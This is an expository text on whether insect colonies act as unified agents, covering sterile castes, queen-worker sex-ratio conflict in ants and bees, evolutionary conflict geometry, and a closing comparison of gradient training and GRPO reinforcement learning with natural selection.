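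Under shared control, both the queen's and the workers' genes matter. Selection acts on the queen's contribution directly and on the workers' contribution in proportion to their relatedness to her:

change = variance of queens' p-scores × (effect in the queen + relatedness × effect in workers)

All six links hold here too, but relatedness can now affect the direction of selection as well as its speed. Suppose the gene in the table also lowers a colony's fitness by 0.1 when the queen carries it. At a relatedness of 0.5, colonies whose queens have the gene have higher fitness, because they gain 0.2 through their workers. At 0.1 they gain only 0.04, so the gene declines.

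### Why low relatedness is enough

For a gene that acts only in workers, any positive relatedness lets selection favour what is good for the colony. In the effort model for partial relatives, by contrast, members related by ½ gave only half the effort that would have been best for the group. The results differ because a sterile worker has no offspring to lose, so her cost c in Hamilton's rule is zero and rb − c is positive whenever r and b are. Low relatedness makes selection slower, as the table shows, and in a small population random drift could then overwhelm it. The links don't capture this effect because they average over drift.

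A daughter who could leave and breed gives up offspring of her own by staying to help. If her mother has mated with only one male, the daughter is related to her siblings by ½ on average (¾ to sisters and ¼ to brothers in ants, bees and wasps), the same as to her own offspring. As Boomsma and Gawne explain, relatedness then cancels out of Hamilton's rule, and selection favours helping whenever the number of extra siblings she raises (b) is greater than the number of offspring she gives up (c). If her mother has mated with many males, the daughter's average relatedness to her siblings falls towards ¼, and selection favours helping only if she raises about two extra siblings for each offspring she gives up.

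This may explain why colonies with permanent castes evolved only where queens mated once, although queens in many of those lineages later began to mate with several males. Once the workers are sterile, lower relatedness no longer causes selection against helping. Extra matings can then spread if they benefit the colony, for example by supplying enough sperm for a larger workforce. Boomsma and Gawne had argued that multiple mating could be stable after the transition as long as some relatedness remained, and Twyman and Gardner give that argument a formal basis.

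However, the model does not closely match what happens when a queen mates with several males. Its formula uses the relatedness between workers and their queen, and a mother is equally related to her daughters however many mates she has. Extra mates reduce the daughters' relatedness to one another, which affects relatedness to the queen only if a young queen takes over her mother's colony, so that the workers are her sisters. The model also omits males, whereas a real worker gets half her genes from her father, and these reach the next generation through the sperm the queen has stored. The conclusion probably still holds, because workers with different fathers share a mother and so are related to all her young.

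### Introducing a whole group at once

In Gardner and Grafen's 2009 analysis, link IV failed for groups with repressed competition because a better group might need several rare variants to meet. Twyman and Gardner avoid this problem by introducing a whole rare variant group, which might have migrated from another population, instead of rare variant individuals. If the new group is better than the resident groups, it leaves more offspring, and link IV holds. They suggest that the same method might also make link IV, and with it link VI, hold for groups with repressed competition.

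But a group's early success may not last if its offspring don't form the same kind of group. In the earlier example, a scout and a guard did well together but badly with any other partner. Suppose one pair in a thousand starts out as a scout and a guard. Both types increase by half in the first generation, which satisfies link IV. Their offspring then pair up at random, and scouts and guards rarely end up together, so both types decline by about 2.5% per generation. After about sixteen more generations, they are back to their original numbers and still declining.

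If a colony's success depends on the queen and her workers carrying different genes, her daughters may not be able to found another colony like it. They are more likely to succeed if the colony's members all carry the same useful genes, although the young queens would still have to find mates with those genes to pass the combination on.

It is also unclear where the better group comes from. Colonies do move, as Twyman and Gardner point out, but a better colony in another population must first have evolved there. If it evolved by selection on rare individuals, the original problem arises again in that population. Random drift could have produced it instead, because drift can make a combination of genes common in a small population even when selection would not.

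In the method's defence, Twyman and Gardner arguably just apply to groups the same lenient standard that Grafen's proof applies to organisms, a comparison Okasha and Paternotte had drawn. That standard is fair if the links are a test of whether colony fitness is the right maximand, but it gives us little reason to expect colonies in a stable population to be well designed.

### How many colonies fit the model

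Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that few species have a single queen with all of the colony's potential to reproduce. Biologists have described this only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs, and ant colonies often have several queens. Either condition allows selection within the colony, and then none of the six links holds exactly.

The assumption that workers are sterile describes their behavior much more accurately than their physical ability to reproduce. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classified 546 ant species by this ability. Workers were completely sterile in 42% of the species, could produce only males in 47%, and could produce both sexes in 11%. Yet in 95% of the species with data, workers had no offspring in normally functioning colonies.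 The researchers inferred some species' classifications from close relatives, so the percentages are approximate.

The 95% figure better reflects workers' present reproductive value, although it omits any sons they have after a queen dies. The 42% figure matters more for links II and IV, which concern new variants. A mutation could make some workers with functioning ovaries start laying eggs, and policing might not stop them all, whereas in workers that cannot reproduce, a mutation would first have to restore that ability.

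The model also omits differences in sex, age and number of chromosome sets. In ants, bees and wasps, males have one set and females have two, which gives queens and workers different interests in the colony's sex ratio. Twyman and Gardner think their assumption that generations don't overlap is probably less harmful.

### Sterile castes and the word "superorganism"

Gardner and Grafen had claimed that a sterile caste is neither necessary for a superorganism, since clonal groups can do without one, nor sufficient, since sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over the sex ratio. The 2026 result doesn't contradict the claim about sufficiency, because its model has no sexes and so leaves out this conflict. The result does establish sterility as a third way to eliminate selection within groups, alongside clonality and repression of competition.

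Boomsma and Gawne think the word "superorganism" should be used more narrowly. They trace it to Herbert Spencer, who applied it to human societies in 1885, and say that Wheeler called ant colonies "organismal" in 1911 and "superorganismal" only later. They want to keep Wheeler's criterion, under which every member of the colony belongs for life to one of several physically distinct castes. The workers in these colonies never mate. Boomsma and Gawne object to applying the word to every social insect colony, because that would include paper wasps, whose helpers can take over as breeders. They also object to reserving it for large, harmonious colonies like the honeybee's, because that would exclude bumblebees.

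In their view, a lack of conflict isn't what makes a colony a superorganism. Ants, bees and wasps have a built-in potential for conflict between queens and workers, and termites don't, yet permanent castes evolved in both groups.

Bumblebee colonies can meet this criterion without meeting the theorem's. In *Bombus wilmattae*, workers produce most of the males, so their reproductive value is far from zero and the six links fail. Boomsma and Gawne still count bumblebee colonies as superorganisms because the workers never mate. By contrast, a cluster of aphid clones with no castes passes Gardner and Grafen's test but fails Wheeler's. *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies* defines organisms by how closely their members' fitness interests align, and argues that alignment is greatest in colonies with distinct queens and workers. That may be right on average, but the bumblebees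 suggest that alignment can be poor even when castes are distinct.

Boomsma and Gawne also say that once a lineage has evolved permanent castes, it never goes back to having workers that can mate. Data from ants cast some doubt on this. Turner and colleagues estimate that ant workers have lost the ability to reproduce sexually about 16 times and regained it about five times, and that complete sterility has evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. The number of reversals depends on an uncertain reconstruction of ancestral ants. The researchers give a probability of 0.59 that the earliest ant workers had full reproductive potential, with an interval from below 0.01 to 0.97.

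### Germ line and body cells

The queen resembles an animal's germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Her workers resemble the soma, the other cells, which keep the body alive and die with it. Twyman and Gardner say their analysis also applies to bodies, with a reproductive value of 1 for the germ line and 0 for the soma.

*Multicellularity in animals* compares a colony founded by a queen with one mate to a body that grows from a single cell. In both cases, helping to produce a relative is worth as much genetically as producing one's own offspring. But a body's cells are clones, while relatedness between siblings in a colony averages only ½. Complex bodies seem to have evolved only from clonal groups of cells, but the 2026 result implies that selection could maintain a body's adaptations at lower relatedness once its soma could no longer reproduce.

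Cells with a reproductive value of zero can still compete inside the body. A tumour cell can outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants normally die with the animal, so its success doesn't affect the genes of later generations. Turner and colleagues mention transmissible cancers as an exception, because their cells spread to new hosts, sometimes of another species. They compare these cancers to social insects that have lost their worker caste and live as parasites in the colonies of other species.

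## Queens against workers: sex ratios in ant colonies

Twyman and Gardner's model leaves out the sexes, so it omits the conflict over sex ratios, one of the most intensively studied conflicts in insect colonies. A mature ant colony uses some of its food to rear workers and the rest to rear winged young queens and males, which fly off to mate. The old queen and her workers differ in their relatedness to the young queens and males, so selection on genes that act in queens favours a different division of food between the sexes than selection on genes that act in workers. Biologists say that each party "prefers" a certain ratio, though no ant needs to know anything about relatedness. If the workers get the ratio they prefer, the colony isn't maximizing its reproduction.

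### Three-quarters to a sister, a quarter to a brother

Ants, bees and wasps are haplodiploid, the term for species whose males develop from unfertilized eggs. As in the honeybee, full sisters share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

A worker is related to her brother by only ¼. The queen passes half of her genes to each daughter and each son, so she is related to both by ½.

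Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, combined these figures with R. A. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio. Suppose every young queen mates once. Each new colony then has one mother and one father, so the males in a population together father as many colonies as the young queens found. If the population puts three times as much food into raising females as into raising males, each unit of food put into males yields three times as many new colonies as a unit put into females.

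At that point the workers have no reason to favour either sex, because a unit invested in sisters (¾ × 1) is worth as much to them as a unit invested in brothers (¼ × 3). If the population invested less than three times as much in females as in males, workers would gain by rearing more sisters, and if it invested more, by rearing more brothers. Under worker control, the population should settle at 3:1 in favour of females. The queen values sons and daughters equally, so she gains by shifting food to whichever sex is getting less, and under her control the population should settle at 1:1.

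The workers' preference is weaker if the queen has mated with several males. With n mates who father equal numbers of daughters, her average relatedness to a sister is ¼ + ½/n. Dividing this by her relatedness to a brother gives the ratio a worker prefers:

(1 + 2/n) : 1

| Queen's mates (n) | Average relatedness to sisters | Relatedness to brothers | Workers' preferred investment, females to males |
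|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2:1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.5:1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2:1 |

The preferred sex ratio also depends on who lays the male eggs. If workers lay all of them, the males that a non-laying worker rears are her nephews, related to her by ⅜ if the queen mated once. That is half her relatedness to a sister, which by itself would make her prefer 2:1. But a male is now worth twice as much as a young queen raised on the same amount of food. He is related by 1 to the young queens of the colony he fathers and by ½ to the males there, who are his laying daughters' sons. The queen he mated with is related to the same offspring by only ½ and ¼. The two differences cancel, so Trivers and Hare conclude that both the queen and the non-laying workers should prefer 1:1. The queen and workers disagree most when the queen lays all the eggs, which is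 also when there is no competition among laying workers.

These predictions come from adding up inclusive fitness, and they can be checked against a model of how genes spread. In *Worker-queen conflict and the evolution of social insects*, Oster, Eshel and Cohen derived the preferred investments from a general expression for inclusive fitness in haplodiploids and found that the result agreed with a detailed genetic model.

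### Why 3:1 is not the colony's optimum

Suppose that a population has settled at 3:1, and that each colony has enough food for 100 young queens or males, which cost the same. The typical colony raises 75 young queens and 25 males. Each young queen mates once, so the average male has three mates. If every young queen succeeds in founding a colony, a single colony could do as follows:

| One colony's brood | New colonies its brood founds or fathers | Worth to the queen | Worth to the workers |
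|---|---|---|---|
| 100 young queens | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 75 young queens, 25 males | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 males | 300 | 150 | 75 |

A colony could double both its reproduction and its queen's inclusive fitness by raising only males. The workers would gain nothing, because their lower relatedness to brothers exactly cancels the brothers' greater success. A gene that made workers rear only males would have no advantage, so the population can stay at 3:1 even though every colony reproduces far less than it could.

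Conversely, in a population with a 1:1 sex ratio, each male has one mate on average. A brood of 100 therefore starts 100 new colonies whatever its mix of sexes, and no colony can do better. But to the workers, a brood of 100 young queens is worth 75, an even mix is worth 50, and a brood of 100 males is worth 25. A gene that made workers rear more sisters would spread even though every colony was already optimal.

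The first case contradicts link IV and the second contradicts link II, if workers control the ratio. This goes somewhat beyond the original theorem, because the value of a male depends on how many males other colonies raise, and groups in Gardner and Grafen's model don't affect one another in this way. But we can still apply the test for a Nash equilibrium, which is whether any colony could do better given what the others are doing. No colony could at 1:1, although every colony could at 3:1.

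Changing what the colony maximizes to give daughters more weight would not make it an agent with a goal that its members share. If a colony founded by a daughter counted three times as much as a colony fathered by a son, all three broods in the table would score the same, and 3:1 would be optimal after all. But this score is the workers' inclusive fitness multiplied by four. It is the wrong score for the queen, and it would have to change with the number of males she had mated with.

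### The first test

Trivers and Hare tested the theory by estimating how ant colonies divide their investment between females and males. They used counts of winged females and males from whole nests that researchers had dug up, and estimated the relative investment in each female from the dry weights of the two sexes. Correcting for weight is necessary because the ratio of males to females varies widely between species. *Prenolepis imparis* raises more than eight males for every young queen, while *Formica pallidefulva* raises fewer than one male for every two young queens. If a young queen weighs six times as much as a male, a colony that raises twice as many males as females still invests 3:1 in females.

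All 21 species with one queen per colony invested more in females than in males, with ratios from 1.57 to 8.88 and an average of 3.45 to 1. The trend across species differed strongly from the one expected at 1:1 but not significantly from the one expected at 3:1. Among the six species with the best data, five had ratios between 2.99 and 4.14. The sixth, the leafcutter ant *Acromyrmex octospinosus*, had a ratio of 1.59. The researchers estimated that queens of this species produce only 63% of the males, so its workers should prefer 1.94 to 1, which is much closer to the observed ratio than 3:1 is.

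Dry weight probably overstates the resources needed to raise females. Detailed measurements of the ant *Tetramorium caespitum* suggested that a female takes only three-quarters of the resources her weight implies, which would lower that species' ratio from 2.98 to 2.25. The same correction would lower the average for all 21 species to about 2.6, which is below the workers' preferred ratio but far above the queen's.

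The paper's best evidence is a comparison with slave-making ants, which raid the nests of other species and carry off young that grow up to rear the raiders' brood. The captive workers are unrelated to that brood, so selection on them doesn't favour either sex, and the slave-making queen should get her preferred 1:1 ratio. Trivers and Hare found data on two slave-making species, in which the ratio averaged 1.00. One of them, *Leptothorax duloticus*, mostly enslaves workers of *Leptothorax curvispinosus*. Those workers rear a brood of about 3:1 in their own nests but close to 1:1 in their captors' nests.

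Other comparisons fitted less closely. In solitary bees and wasps, mothers provision their own young without workers, so the theory predicts equal investment. Natural nests of 17 species averaged 1.07:1, but artificial nests gave ratios of about 1.3 or 1.4 when the researchers estimated investment from cell size and about 2 when they used dry weight. Termites have two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, so their workers should also prefer 1:1. The average for nine termite species was 1.62, though Trivers and Hare considered the data thin. *Psithyrus variabilis*, a bee that takes over bumblebee nests, should invest equally if its queen has control, but the estimate was 2:1, so this prediction seems to have failed. The weights may be misleading, because the researchers weighed females that had not yet lost weight in hibernation.

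### Competition between brothers

In 1977, Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman disputed both the data and the explanation. Their main alternative was local mate competition, in which brothers compete for mates. If a colony's males could mate only with the ten young queens from their own nest, and one male could mate with all ten, raising a second male would add nothing to the colony's reproduction. Such a colony should invest mostly in females whether the queen or the workers control the ratio, so a female bias could be optimal for the colony as a whole.

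Trivers and Hare had considered part of this possibility. They calculated that inbreeding alone could make queens and workers prefer at most 2:1, so ratios between 2:1 and 3:1 would have to reflect the workers' preference for sisters. Ratios above 3:1 would require extreme patterns of dispersal. They also considered their best-studied species, the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, to be outbred, and its ratio was 3.54. These points don't exclude local mate competition, because strong competition between brothers can produce a large bias, and the estimates of investment were uncertain. But local mate competition alone explains why slave-makers invest equally in the two sexes only if their males also happen to disperse more widely than the males of related species, which isn't impossible with only two slave-making species.

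Later surveys confirmed the general pattern. Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, cite several in which ant species with one queen per colony invested more in females and species with several queens invested slightly more in males. They point out that this difference also has more than one explanation. Workers in species with several queens are less closely related to the females they rear, which weakens their preference for females. But young queens in those species often stay at home, where they compete with their mother and sisters for space. This makes extra daughters less valuable to everyone, which would shift investment towards males even if relatedness had no effect.

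### Different colonies in one population

Boomsma and Grafen avoided this difficulty in two papers in 1990 and 1991. They considered colonies in the same population that differ in relatedness asymmetry, which is the workers' relatedness to the females they rear divided by their relatedness to the males. These colonies send their young into the same pool of mates, so a unit invested in males contributes equally to new colonies whichever colony invests it. The value of that investment to the workers, however, differs between colonies.

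Suppose the queen mated once in seven of every ten colonies and twice in the other three. If the first group raises only females and the second only males, the population invests 2.33 times as much in females as in males. Food spent on males then brings 2.33 times the return of the same amount spent on females.

| Queen's mates | Value to workers of food spent on sisters | Value to workers of food spent on brothers | What the workers should rear |
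|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 | only females |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 | only males |

Each group of workers is doing the best it can, so this pattern, called a split sex ratio, is stable. If queens controlled the sex ratio, there would be no split, because every queen values sons and daughters equally however many times she has mated. Colonies acting to increase their own reproduction wouldn't split this way either. In the example, the colonies that raise females could more than double their output of new colonies by raising males instead.

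Liselotte Sundström reported a split of this kind in the wood ant *Formica truncorum* in 1994. Colonies whose queens had mated once raised mostly females, and colonies whose queens had mated several times raised mostly males. Two years later, Sundström, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller found the same pattern in *Formica exsecta*. The queens laid similar proportions of male eggs however many times they had mated, but workers with a once-mated mother had eliminated many of the males by the pupal stage. The association between whether a queen had mated once or several times and her colony's proportion of females held in both 1994 (p = 0.006) and 1995 (p = 0.0001).

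Workers' relatedness to the brood also changes if a daughter replaces the queen. The workers then rear nieces and nephews and are equally related to both, so their preferred sex ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1. Researchers have tested this in sweat bees, whose colonies last only one season.

Meunier and colleagues searched more than 700 studies and found seven species with usable data on either kind of difference. For each species, they calculated the correlation between relatedness asymmetry and investment in females. If workers control investment, this correlation should be positive.

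| Species | Source of the difference | Colonies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halictus rubicundus* (sweat bee) | queen replacement | 47 | 0.79 |
| *Formica truncorum* (ant) | number of mates | 17 | 0.75 |
| *Formica exsecta* (ant) | number of mates | 42 | 0.52 |
| *Augochlorella striata* (sweat bee) | queen replacement | 38 | 0.44 |
| *Lasioglossum laevissimum* (sweat bee) | queen replacement | 36 | 0.30 |
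| *Bombus hypnorum* (bumblebee) | number of mates | 11 | 0.08 |
| *Lasius niger* (ant) | number of mates | 64 | −0.05 |

The average correlation was 0.457 (95% confidence interval 0.211 to 0.674), which means that relatedness asymmetry accounts for 20.9% of the variation among colonies. That is well above the 3.6% average in ecology and evolution, but it leaves almost 80% unexplained. The evidence also comes from few species, and the largest sample, from the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, showed no effect. Meunier and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but 15 unpublished studies with no effect would have been enough to make the average non-significant.

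Some of the remaining variation needs no special explanation, because at the workers' equilibrium of 3:1, a colony's workers do equally well with any mixture of sisters and brothers. Selection therefore fixes the population's average ratio but not each colony's, so weather, food supply or age could have a large effect on any one colony's ratio.

Colony size can also affect the sex ratio. Frank (1987), in *Variable sex ratio among colonies of ants*, observed that small colonies often produce mostly males and large ones mostly females. His model explains this by local mate competition, even when the competing males are only slightly related and the population's overall ratio hardly changes. A researcher who finds that colonies specialize in one sex therefore has to show that they do so according to relatedness, not just size.

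Workers may also find it hard to detect how often their mother has mated. She mated before they were born, so they would have to infer it from the colony's genetic diversity, perhaps through differences in smell. Queen replacement should be easier to notice, and the average correlation was higher for it than for mating frequency (0.55 compared with 0.37). But the difference was far from significant, with only three species in one group and four in the other.

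Meunier and colleagues also examined 15 species in which colonies differed in their number of queens. Colonies with more queens tended to raise more males, as expected, but the number of queens explained only 5% of the variation in sex ratio, and the effect was no longer significant after a correction for possible missing studies. In *Pheidole pallidula*, colonies with several queens raised more females than colonies with one. Relatedness asymmetry did not differ significantly between the two, so worker control predicted no difference in sex ratio.

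Meunier and colleagues also report a broader count that includes results without usable effect sizes. In that count, 19 of 25 species or populations showed the predicted split. Bourke (2015) judges that the evidence has largely confirmed the theory for both populations and individual colonies. The theory predicts the direction in which workers will shift the ratio well, but the size of the shift much less well.

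### Queens who limit the choice

Workers can only rear the eggs they have. If a queen lays few fertilized eggs, her workers have few females to rear, and they may do better to rear the males than to destroy them and end up with a small brood.

In 2001, Luc Passera and colleagues demonstrated this kind of queen control in the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, which had been Trivers and Hare's best-studied example of a female-biased species. Some fire ant colonies raise mostly males and others mostly females. When the researchers swapped queens between the two kinds, colonies shifted towards the sex that their new queen's original colony had been raising. Relatedness asymmetry did not vary among these colonies, so it could not explain why they specialized. Fire ant queens evidently have considerable power over the sex ratio, even though the species' average once seemed to show that workers controlled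 it.

Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann (2019), in *Sex-allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, modelled such divided control in colonies that live for one season. In the main version, genes in the queen set the proportion of female eggs, and genes in the workers determine how many female larvae become new queens instead of workers. The colony first grows by raising only workers, then switches to raising young queens and males. Avila and colleagues found that in this model the queen wins the conflict over the sex ratio, while the workers determine how large the colony grows and how much it produces. An older model without the growth phase had predicted a compromise between the two preferred ratios.

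The conflict also makes the colony switch to reproduction earlier, after it has raised fewer workers. An earlier model by Michael Bulmer found that this reduces the total weight of young queens and males that the colony can raise. This loss would not be visible in the sex ratio, so a colony investing at the queen's preferred ratio might appear free of conflict even though conflict had left it with too few workers.

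The model also predicts, contrary to standard theory, that if males mature before young queens, colonies whose workers are more closely related to the young queens should invest proportionately less in them. It is therefore risky to infer from the sex ratio alone whether the queen or the workers are in control, at least in bumblebees, wasps and other insects with annual colonies.

### The traits that the conflict leaves alone

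The evidence counts against colony optimization of the sex ratio even if workers only partly control it. A colony that maximized its own reproduction would raise more of whichever sex the population was investing in less, and its workers would have no reason to eliminate males according to how many times their mother had mated. The investment data from single-queen ants also count against colony optimization, unless local mate competition is much stronger in those species than Trivers and Hare supposed. Queen control can bring a colony closer to its optimum, but only because the sex ratio that is best for the queen is also best for the colony.

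Queens and workers can disagree about the sex ratio and still share an interest in other traits. If the typical colony in the earlier table found 10% more food and divided it in the same proportions, its brood would be worth 10% more to both the queen and the workers. Both therefore gain from better foraging, nest repair and defence, as long as these don't affect the ratio. Selection could shape those traits to maximize the colony's reproduction while shaping the feeding of male and female larvae differently. This result is weaker than the one for a single organism, where the same maximand applies to every trait.

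Differences in relatedness don't always lead to open conflict either. In a colony whose queen has mated several times, each worker would gain if her full sisters became queens instead of her half-sisters. Bourke calls this a potential conflict, and uses "actual conflict" only when the difference has some physical expression, such as fighting. This potential conflict doesn't become an actual one because workers can't reliably tell full sisters from half-sisters in the same nest. Conflict over the sex ratio can become actual because workers need only tell male brood from female brood, and in *Formica exsecta* they do eliminate males.

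### Damage to traits that nobody disputes

We may not be able to set the sex ratio aside and treat the rest of the colony's phenotype as the work of a single agent. Rautiala and Gardner (2023) show why in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*. They start from a model of Fisher's in which each trait is a coordinate, so an organism's whole phenotype is a point in space, and the best phenotype is another point. Mutations move the phenotype in random directions, and a mutation spreads only if it brings the phenotype closer to the best one.

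Their version has two optima, one for each of two conflicting parties. Each mutation is assigned to one party with a fixed probability, and it spreads if it brings the phenotype closer to that party's optimum, even if it moves the phenotype further from the other's. In an ant colony, the parties could be the queen and the workers, provided some mutations act only through queens and others only through workers.

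Suppose the queen's optimum for a trait is 0, the workers' is 1, and the trait is now at 0.5. A mutation acting through the queen could spread by moving the trait to −0.4, which is 0.4 from her optimum instead of 0.5. A mutation acting through the workers could then spread by moving it to 2.3, which is 1.3 from their optimum instead of 1.4. The trait would then be worse for both the queen and the workers than it was at the start. It never reaches a stable value, and Rautiala and Gardner find that if all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to put the trait outside the range between the two optima as inside it.

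A sex ratio can't overshoot without limit, since a colony can't raise more than 100% females. The more important result for colonies concerns a second trait, such as the depth of the nest, on which everyone agrees. Suppose that nest depth is exactly right, which we can call 0, and that a mutation acting through the queen changes both traits:

| | Contested trait | Nest depth | Distance from the queen's optimum |
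|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mutation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the mutation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

The mutation spreads because the queen gains more from its effect on the first trait than she loses from its effect on the second, even though the new depth is worse for everyone. Later mutations may correct the depth, but while the conflict continues, other mutations with harmful side effects can spread. In Fisher's original model, which has a single optimum, the phenotype can only get closer to it.

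The damage grows with the number of traits. Each uncontested trait ends up about as far from its optimum as the contested one, so the total distance from the optimum increases roughly with the square root of the number of traits. With two or more traits and equal control, both parties do so badly on average that each would be better off conceding the contested trait. Neither concedes, because selection acts only on immediate effects, and giving up control would make the conceding party worse off at the next step. The harm is greatest when the parties are evenly matched and declines as one gains control.

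Modularity limits the damage because each mutation in a fully modular organism or colony changes only one trait. In that case the mutation in the table could not occur, and a mutation that changed only nest depth would spread only if it brought the depth closer to its optimum. The uncontested traits therefore all reach their optimum, while the contested trait keeps fluctuating. Rautiala and Gardner suggest that modularity is an overlooked condition for groups to evolve into individuals in their own right.

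Other biologists had already proposed that a superorganism consists only of the colony traits that are free from conflict. They would include gathering resources, as in cooperative foraging, but exclude dividing resources between male and female brood. Rautiala and Gardner's model implies that this distinction works only if the genes for the two kinds of trait are separate enough, but it doesn't establish how separate they are in any ant. A gene that affects how workers recognize male larvae might have no effect on how they forage, but a gene that changes how much they feed all larvae could easily affect the sex ratio, the number of workers and the colony's growth together. The model's most dramatic results also assume that large mutations are as likely as small ones. Smaller mutations would keep the traits closer to their optima.

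## AI training and model choice tested against the theorem's assumptions

In every case so far, animals with different genes left different numbers of offspring. AI developers instead mostly improve a model by having a computer calculate how the model should change and then change it. But the equation for this method closely resembles one for natural selection, and some researchers argue that AI systems already evolve in Darwin's sense, or soon will.

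### How gradient training works

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are the learned numbers that fix how it responds. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and calculates a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

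change in weights = −learning rate × gradient of loss

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, its loss is w⁴/4 − 4w³/3 + 3w²/2 + 9/4, and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Weight | Loss | Gradient | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 0.625 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.39 | −1.125 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the weight starts at 1.5, training moves it to 3, where the loss is zero. If it starts at 0.5, training moves it to 0, where it stays with a loss of 2.25. A weight of 0 is a local minimum because any small change increases the loss, even though changing the weight to 3 would eliminate it.

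### Gradient descent and Lande's equation

The biologist Russell Lande's equation for the response to selection has almost the same form:

change in mean trait = genetic covariance × gradient of log mean fitness

The signs differ only because training reduces loss and selection increases fitness. With several traits, the genetic covariance is a matrix that shows how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together. Suppose the fitness of deer increases with speed, with a slope of 0.5, and leg length has no direct effect on fitness. If the heritable variance in speed is 0.4 and its covariance with leg length is 0.2, one generation of selection raises speed by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and leg length by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Leg length increases only because it covaries with speed. If the deer had no heritable variation in speed, neither trait would change, however steep the slope.

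Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both equations from Price's equation. On his account, most learning algorithms multiply a force (the slope of performance) by a metric, which rescales the step in each direction. They may then add a bias, such as momentum from earlier steps, and some random noise. In natural selection, the metric is whatever covariance the population has. In plain gradient descent, it is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. Engineers can replace it with a better metric if they have enough computing power to calculate it.

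Frank states that this law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. That makes it very general, but fitting the law doesn't show that an algorithm is a case of natural selection.

The main difference is that gradient training has one current set of weights, not a population. Covariance measures how variants differ, so with a single set of weights it is zero. The whole change then falls in the second term of Price's full equation, the term for differences between parent and offspring that Gardner and Grafen's assumptions had removed. Frank connects the two cases by letting a population shrink around its mean until the regression of fitness on traits becomes a gradient. He then treats the covariance as a description of geometry that no longer requires a population. This works mathematically, but link V is about agents that differ from one another, and gradient training has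 no such agents.

Some algorithms do keep a population. Evolution strategies, which Frank also describes, try many sets of weights scattered around the current one, score them and move towards the better ones. They are useful when nobody can calculate a gradient. One popular version, CMA-ES, is designed to maintain the variation that natural selection tends to use up.

In the one-weight model, links I and II hold at w = 3, where the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and no change would help. Link III fails at w = 0.5, because the weight changes even though the only agent is, trivially, "equally" suboptimal. Gradient training needs no variant to make an improvement, unlike selection, which can't improve a population of identical animals until one appears.

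At 0 the model is suboptimal, but training no longer changes it and no small change would improve it. Links IV and VI therefore fail, and a model that has stopped changing in training isn't necessarily optimal.

Grafen's defence of link VI under heterozygote advantage doesn't carry over to gradient training. By that defence, the resident wouldn't count as stable, because a variant with a weight of 3 would beat it if introduced. This assumes that such a variant can arise, which is generous for animals and false for gradient training, where the slope and the learning rate limit how far each step goes. Training can still escape a local minimum, because developers usually calculate each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and Frank explains that the resulting noise can carry the weights over a low hill. But noise doesn't guarantee escape, and link VI requires that guarantee.

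### Four answers from one set of weights

Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model.

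*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the method into four steps: sample some answers, score them, normalize the scores and update the weights. Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two right answers an "advantage" of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. The weight update then makes the model more likely to produce the right answers' sequences of tokens and less likely to produce the wrong answers'.

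The answers compete in that each one's advantage depends on the others' scores. A right answer would have an advantage of 1.73 if the other three were wrong, but only 0.58 if two of them were right. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero, and *RePO* (2025) notes that this weakens learning on questions that are too easy or too hard. But the model generates each answer independently, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) points out, so the answers can't help or hinder one another directly.

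This is more like one animal trying four ways to open a nut and remembering the two that worked than like within-group competition among clones. The four answers come from identical weights and differ only because the model picks tokens partly at random. If a p-score records the weights, all four answers have the same p-score and the within-group covariance is zero. A successful answer also leaves no descendants of its own. The update goes to the shared weights, which produced the failures too, and all later answers come from the changed weights.

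Rad and colleagues instead treat each kind of answer as a type in a population, with the model's probability of producing it as its frequency. They get something close to the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in which types with above-average fitness become more common, and they describe GRPO as "like a natural selection".

Their equations also show that the likeness is limited. If p is the share of wrong answers, the replicator equation changes p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), whereas GRPO changes it at a rate proportional to the square of p(1 − p). For the same difference in fitness, reducing the share of right answers from half to 1% lowers the replicator rate about 25-fold and the GRPO rate about 640-fold. Rare successes therefore spread much more slowly under GRPO than they would in an evolving population.

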